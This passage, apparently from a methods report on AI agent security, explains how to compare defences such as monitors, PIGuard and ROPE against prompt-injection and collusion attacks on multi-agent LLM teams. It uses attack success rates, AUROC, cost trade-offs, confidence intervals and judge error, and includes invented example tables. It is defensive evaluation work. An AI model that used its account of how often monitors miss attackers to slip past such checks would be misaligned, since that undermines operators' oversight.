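Four of the nine options remain. The guardian dominates the monitor at a threshold of 0.5, but the monitor dominates the guardian at 0.8 and 0.9, so a comparison at one threshold wouldn't settle which is better. Dominance also keeps some options that few operators would choose. The monitor at 0.8 remains only because its clean task success is half a point higher than the guardian's at 0.5, although the monitor lets through 20% of attacks and the guardian only 12%.

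Adding a second attack makes dominance rarer. If the operator also counts collusion, none of the four defences at its default setting dominates another or having no defence. The guardian, for instance, had a collusion ASR of 34%, against 30% with no defence. But that gap is two runs out of 50, so a strict dominance rule can reject a good defence because of noise.

A more practical rule is to set a margin for acceptable loss in advance. If the operator would accept losing up to 10 points of clean task success, the monitor at 0.5 passes, because the 95% interval for its loss ends at 9.0 points. It would fail with a margin of 5 points, because the interval includes larger losses.

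When Ma and colleagues tested the text filter PIGuard and the information-tracking defence ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE did better on both clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy was 43.3% with ROPE and 25.0% with PIGuard. The fixed attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against ROPE and 6.6% against PIGuard, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.9% and 14.8% of the time, respectively. Four of the six people who ran this test also developed ROPE, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

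### Why AUROC is a diagnosis

Dominance as defined here leaves out AUROC. If two defences leave the same harm and the same clean accuracy, an operator who deploys them as they are gains nothing by choosing the one with the higher AUROC. A higher AUROC is valuable because it can reduce harm or false alarms, but the other two measures already include both effects, so counting AUROC as well would count the same improvement twice.

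The case for including it is that defences can be adjusted. A high AUROC means that a better threshold exists, at least for the cases in the test. If a detector has an AUROC of $A$, then at some threshold

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

To see why, let $J$ be the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold. The ROC curve then never rises above the line TPR = FPR + $J$, and the area under that line, with TPR capped at 1, is $1 - (1-J)^2/2$. Since $A$ can't exceed this area, $J$ can't be smaller than the bound.

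On the MRT test, the GRAD detector's AUROC was 86.60%, but its true and false positive rates were only 25 points apart at its chosen thresholds. If the same scores produced both results, some threshold would have given a gap of at least 48 points, so the detector was better than its results at the chosen thresholds suggest. Finding a good threshold before deployment is harder, though, because the operator doesn't have the test labels.

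AUROC therefore matters to researchers deciding which defence to develop further, and to operators who can retune the threshold or change what happens to flagged agents. Other operators should ignore it once they know the attack success rate and task accuracy.

### A combined score

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agent teams in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with 300 attack cases of six kinds and 100 harmless tasks. It combines safety and useful work into one number, the Effective Robustness Score (ERS), and compares models and ways of organising a team. The same formula could also compare defences.

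The score starts with four possible outcomes of an attack. $A_1$ is the percentage of cases in which the team refuses immediately, and $A_2$ the percentage in which it starts and then refuses. In $A_3$ it never refuses but the attack fails anyway, and in $A_4$ the attack succeeds. The raw safety score for one attack is

$$A_1 + 0.5A_2 - 0.5A_3 - A_4$$

which runs from −100 to 100. Kavathekar and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the attacks to get $S$. They measure useful work, $P$, as the average percentage of a task's necessary tools that the team calls correctly when there is no attack. The ERS is the harmonic mean of the two:

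$$\text{ERS} = \frac{2SP}{S+P}$$

Consider two invented defences that face a single attack.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusal, $A_1$ | 80 | 30 |
| Late refusal, $A_2$ | 10 | 10 |
| No refusal, attack fails, $A_3$ | 10 | 30 |
| Attack succeeds, $A_4$ | 0 | 30 |
| Raw safety score | 80 | −10 |
| Safety after rescaling, $S$ | 90 | 45 |
| Useful work, $P$ | 45 | 90 |
| ERS | 60 | 60 |

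Defences A and B tie, even though A stops every attack, while B lets 30% succeed but supports twice as much work. A bank would probably want A for agents that can make payments, and a newsroom might prefer B for agents that only draft headlines.

Similar ties occur in the published results. Teams running on Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and taking turns in a fixed order had an ERS of 25.91, with a safety score of 54.46 and a work score of 17.00. Teams running on Qwen3-8B in another turn-taking framework had almost the same ERS, 24.99, with a safety score of 15.54 and a work score of 63.75.

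The harmonic mean sensibly gives an ERS of 0 to a defence that refuses everything, which would have a safety score of 100 and a work score of 0. An ordinary average would give it 50. But the formula also fixes the relative value of safety and work. For a small change, one point of $P$ raises the ERS as much as $(S/P)^2$ points of $S$. One point of work is therefore worth four points of safety at A's position, and the reverse is true at B's. These rates depend only on the current scores, not on the harm an attack or an unfinished task would cause.

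The safety score is also a poor fit for defences that isolate agents or block actions. If such a defence stopped every attack without any agent refusing, all the cases would fall under $A_3$. The raw score would be −50, or 25 out of 100 after rescaling, even though the attack success rate was zero.

It is also unclear how the published scores were rescaled. Mapping −100 to 0 and 100 to 100, as in the example above, gives a safety score of 16.4 for GPT-4 teams with a central orchestrator, but the published figure is 35.36. The rescaling may have used the lowest and highest scores observed in the comparison. If so, adding or removing one system could change the scores of all the others.

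### Expected cost

An operator who can estimate the cost of an attack can make the trade-off explicit. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that are attacked, $H$ the harm from one successful attack and $V$ the value of one completed task, in the same currency. If a defence lowers the attack success rate by $\Delta\text{ASR}$ and clean accuracy by $\Delta C$, it pays when

$$p \cdot \Delta\text{ASR} \cdot H \;>\; (1-p)\cdot \Delta C \cdot V$$

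The left side is the harm prevented per task, and the right side is the value of the work lost on tasks without an attack. The ASR here must be measured per run or task. If it were measured per agent, $H$ would have to be the harm from one agent going wrong.

PIGuard lowered the clean accuracy of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents on AgentDojo by 35.1 points. Suppose it also lowers the attack success rate by 10 points. That is generous for the fixed attack, which succeeded in under 8.2% of cases even without a defence. If one task in 100 is attacked, $H/V$ must exceed

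$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.351}{0.01 \times 0.10} \approx 350$$

So if a completed task is worth $2, PIGuard pays only if a successful attack costs more than about $700.

The same filter looks much better on a weaker agent. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, PIGuard lowered clean accuracy by 21.7 points but cut the fixed attack's success rate by 44.5 points, from 51.1% to 6.6%. ROPE lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points and cut the success rate by 49.0 points. The table shows how large the harm from a successful attack must be, as a multiple of the value of a completed task, for each defence to be worth using.

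| Share of tasks attacked | PIGuard, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | ROPE, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,500 | 490 | 68 |
| 1 in 100 | 350 | 48 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 32 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

The rule leaves out any change in task accuracy during attacks, $U_{\text{on}} - U_{\text{off}}$. Including it would add $p\,(U_{\text{on}} - U_{\text{off}})\,V$ to the left side. On AgentDyn, PIGuard lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under the fixed attack from 35.4% to 25.4%. Including this drop barely changes the break-even ratio of 48 if one task in 100 is attacked, but raises the ratio from 0.49 to 0.71 if half of all tasks are attacked. The simplification is therefore harmless when attacks are rare, but it could matter for an agent that attackers target constantly.

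The share of tasks attacked is usually the hardest number to estimate, partly because attackers may turn up more often once they find a weak defence. An operator who knows $H$ and $V$ can instead work out the attack frequency at which the defence breaks even:

$$p^* = \frac{\Delta C \cdot V}{\Delta C \cdot V + \Delta\text{ASR}\cdot H}$$

If a successful attack costs 1,000 times as much as a task is worth, PIGuard breaks even with DeepSeek-v4-Pro when about one task in 290 is attacked, and with GPT-4o-mini when about one in 2,100 is. Judging whether attacks exceed that rate can be easier than estimating their exact frequency. The rule compares averages, though, so an operator who couldn't survive one very large loss has reason to use more protection than it calls for.

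### How much the numbers could move

Most of the published differences come from small tests. Hagag and colleagues report an ASR of 12% for the monitor, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 23.8%, which fits six successful attacks in 50 runs. They use the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat{r}$ in $n$ independent runs, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{r} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

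The Wilson interval works better than the textbook "rate plus or minus two standard errors" when rates are close to zero. In the malware test, no attack succeeded in 160 attempts with the monitor on. The textbook interval would have no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.3%.

Fifty runs are enough to show that the monitor helped, because the attack success rate was 72% without it, 12% at a threshold of 0.5 and 20% at a threshold of 0.8. They aren't enough to choose between the two thresholds. If the true rates were 12% and 20%, an evaluator would need about 325 separate runs at each threshold for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

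Running both options on the same tasks can reduce that number. Some tasks are hard for every team, and comparing results task by task removes much of this variation. If $X$ and $Y$ are the results with and without a defence,

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

so the difference becomes more precise when the two results tend to rise and fall together. The dual-LLM defence is a good example. Its clean task success had an interval of 37.0% to 55.5%, and the undefended team's was 47.0% to 63.5%. These overlap, and a reader might conclude that the defence had no clear cost. But the paired comparison found a clear loss of 9.2 points.

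The cost rule also works with intervals. The best estimates are that the monitor lowers clean task success by 3.5 points and ASR by 60 points, so if one task in 100 is attacked, it is worth using when $H$ is more than 5.8 times $V$. At the unfavourable ends of both intervals, a 9.0-point loss and a 46-point fall, the ratio rises to 19. An operator who would lose 100 times the value of a task in an attack therefore doesn't need a larger test to make this decision.

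### The size of XG-Guard's test

The steps of 1/225 in Pan and colleagues' AUROC values could come from averaging over only 15 teams, with 15 malicious-benign pairs each. This would be a simpler explanation than the top-three labelling suggested earlier.

The attack success rates don't fit that explanation. Fifteen teams with five benign agents each would give 75 answers, but rates such as 26.33% and 19.67% don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 75. They equal 79 and 59 out of 300, which fits 60 teams. Top-three labelling therefore remains the more likely explanation, unless Pan and colleagues calculated AUROC on only a quarter of their runs.

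Sixty teams is still a fairly small test. If that reading of the AUROC is right, and each attacker is caught independently, XG-Guard's 90.67% for random topologies under the CommonsenseQA prompt attack has an interval of about ±4 points, and BlindGuard's 75.11% has an interval of about ±5. The gap between them is too large to be due to chance, but a gap of two or three points between other methods could be.

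### Repeated runs and renamed tools

A model can behave differently when it receives exactly the same input twice. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), two test conditions turned out to be byte-for-byte identical. With GPT-5-mini, their attack success rates still differed by about two points, even with 609 runs per condition. A single run of a smaller test could easily differ by more.

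The main experiments changed the names of an agent's tools while keeping the attack and the scoring the same. In one benchmark, the attacker's tools had names such as "DNSPoisoning". Replacing these with neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration" raised the share of attacks that GPT-5-mini carried out without refusing, from 36.7% to 48.3%. In another benchmark, giving neutral tools threatening names lowered that share from 32.0% to 21.0%. Harmless names of the same length and format produced most of the same fall, so the threatening words don't explain all of it.

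The result for AgentDojo is less certain. Karamchandani and colleagues added threatening words to the name and description of an ordinary tool that both the user's task and the attack needed. The attack success rate hardly changed, but GPT-4o-mini's clean accuracy on tasks that needed the tool fell by 5.4 points, from 33.9% to 28.6%. Clean accuracy also rose by 5.2 points on tasks that didn't use the tool, which the new wording doesn't explain. The researchers say the model's online service may have changed during the experiment, and they call the effect suggestive.

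Either explanation is a problem for anyone comparing defences, because five points is more than the estimated drop in clean task success from adding the monitor. An evaluator can guard against drift by alternating runs with the defence on and off, rather than finishing one set first. Repeating the comparison with a second set of tool names would test whether the result depends on wording. Karamchandani and colleagues didn't test defences, so we don't know whether renaming tools can change which defence ranks highest.

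### Errors by model judges

Intervals for sampling error also assume that each run was scored correctly. The model that judged ORBIT's runs gave the same verdict 95.4% of the time when it scored them again. It agreed with a second model on 92.5% of about 1,300 decisions, and with a human on 91 of 100 samples. Only one person did the human check, so there is no estimate of how often two people would disagree.

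An error rate of 9% can matter a lot when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the judge wrongly counts a share $a$ of failed attacks as successes and misses a share $b$ of successful ones. The true attack success rate is then

$$\frac{\text{observed ASR} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If the judge mislabelled 9% of successful attacks and 9% of failed ones, an observed attack success rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of 3.7%, and an observed 72% to a true 77%. The monitor would then have lowered the rate by 73 percentage points instead of 60. Equal error rates in both directions therefore make a good defence look weaker than it is. If the judge mostly missed subtle attacks, the observed rates would be too low instead.

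A judge's reliability can also differ between attacks. In TAMAS, the judge's average F1 against human labels was 89%, but it was 100% for injected instructions and 75% for agents that contradict one another.

The same judge should score every run, with or without a defence. In ORBIT's browsing test, GPT-4o scored the undefended runs and GPT-4.1 scored the defended ones. The change of judge could therefore explain some of the large drop that all four defences appeared to achieve with Qwen3-235B, though probably not all of it.

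### A minimum results table

A small table can show everything an operator needs for these comparisons. In this invented example, eight agents hold different documents and answer 200 questions together. The team answers the same questions under every defence, both without an attack and with three of the agents malicious. The attack succeeds if the team gives the attacker's chosen answer. The floor is how often the team gives that answer without an attack. All figures except AUROC are percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

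| Measure | No defence | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Defence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per agent, averaged within teams | – | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Malicious agents flagged at the threshold used | – | 30 (25–35) | 40 (34–46) | 97 (95–99) | 92 (89–95) |
| Benign agents flagged in clean runs at that threshold | – | 1 (0–2) | 37 (34–40) | 30 (26–34) | 4 (3–6) |
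| ASR, team answers | 40 (33–47) | 33 (27–40) | 22 (17–28) | 6 (3–10) | 6 (3–10) |
| No-attack floor for ASR | 3 (1–6) | 3 (1–6) | 4 (2–8) | 5 (3–9) | 3 (1–6) |
| Clean accuracy | 85 (79–89) | 85 (79–89) | 72 (65–78) | 62 (55–68) | 84 (78–88) |
| Accuracy under attack | 48 (41–55) | 54 (47–61) | 58 (51–65) | 60 (53–67) | 55 (48–62) |
| Attacks tested | Fixed prompt attack | Fixed prompt attack | Fixed prompt attack | Fixed prompt attack | Fixed prompt attack |

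The intervals for team answers are Wilson intervals. Those for AUROC and flagged agents would come from resampling whole runs, because agents in the same run influence one another.

The definition of ASR needs its own entry because it can change the reported rate severalfold. In TAMAS, for example, collusion against GPT-4o teams that took turns succeeded in 6% of cases when success required both colluding agents to use their malicious tools, but in 48% when it required at least one of them to do so.

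**High AUROC, high ASR.** Defence 1 ranks agents well but flags only 30% of the attackers, so its threshold is too high. By the earlier bound, an AUROC of 0.95 means that some threshold would separate the true and false positive rates by at least 68 points if it applied to each team separately. The current gap is about 29 points. If the defence already flagged 90% of the attackers, lowering the threshold would help little, and the high ASR would more likely come from late detection or from attackers that can still act after the defence cuts their links.

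Defence 2 has an AUROC close to chance, yet it lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 22%. Cutting links at random could cause this drop, and the 13-point loss of clean accuracy fits that explanation. The next test should therefore include the random-removal baseline.

**Low ASR, low clean accuracy.** Defence 3 lowers the attack success rate almost to its floor, but it flags 30% of benign agents in clean runs. Accuracy is nearly the same with an attack (60%) as without one (62%), so the defence causes most of the accuracy loss. Its operator could raise the flagging threshold, or have flagged agents check their answers instead of isolating them.

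Defence 4 has a low ASR and barely reduces accuracy in clean runs, but the team answers only 55% of questions correctly under attack. The defence rarely flags benign agents, so false alarms are an unlikely cause. The team probably needs documents that the isolated agents hold. Giving those documents to another agent, or repairing the corrupted agents, might improve accuracy under attack more than a better detector would.

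Defence 4 dominates defences 2 and 3 on attack success rate and clean accuracy. It does not dominate defence 1, whose clean accuracy is one point higher, although that difference is well within the noise. If the difference were real and one task in 100 were attacked, defence 4 would still be the better choice whenever the harm from a successful attack was more than about four times the value of a task.
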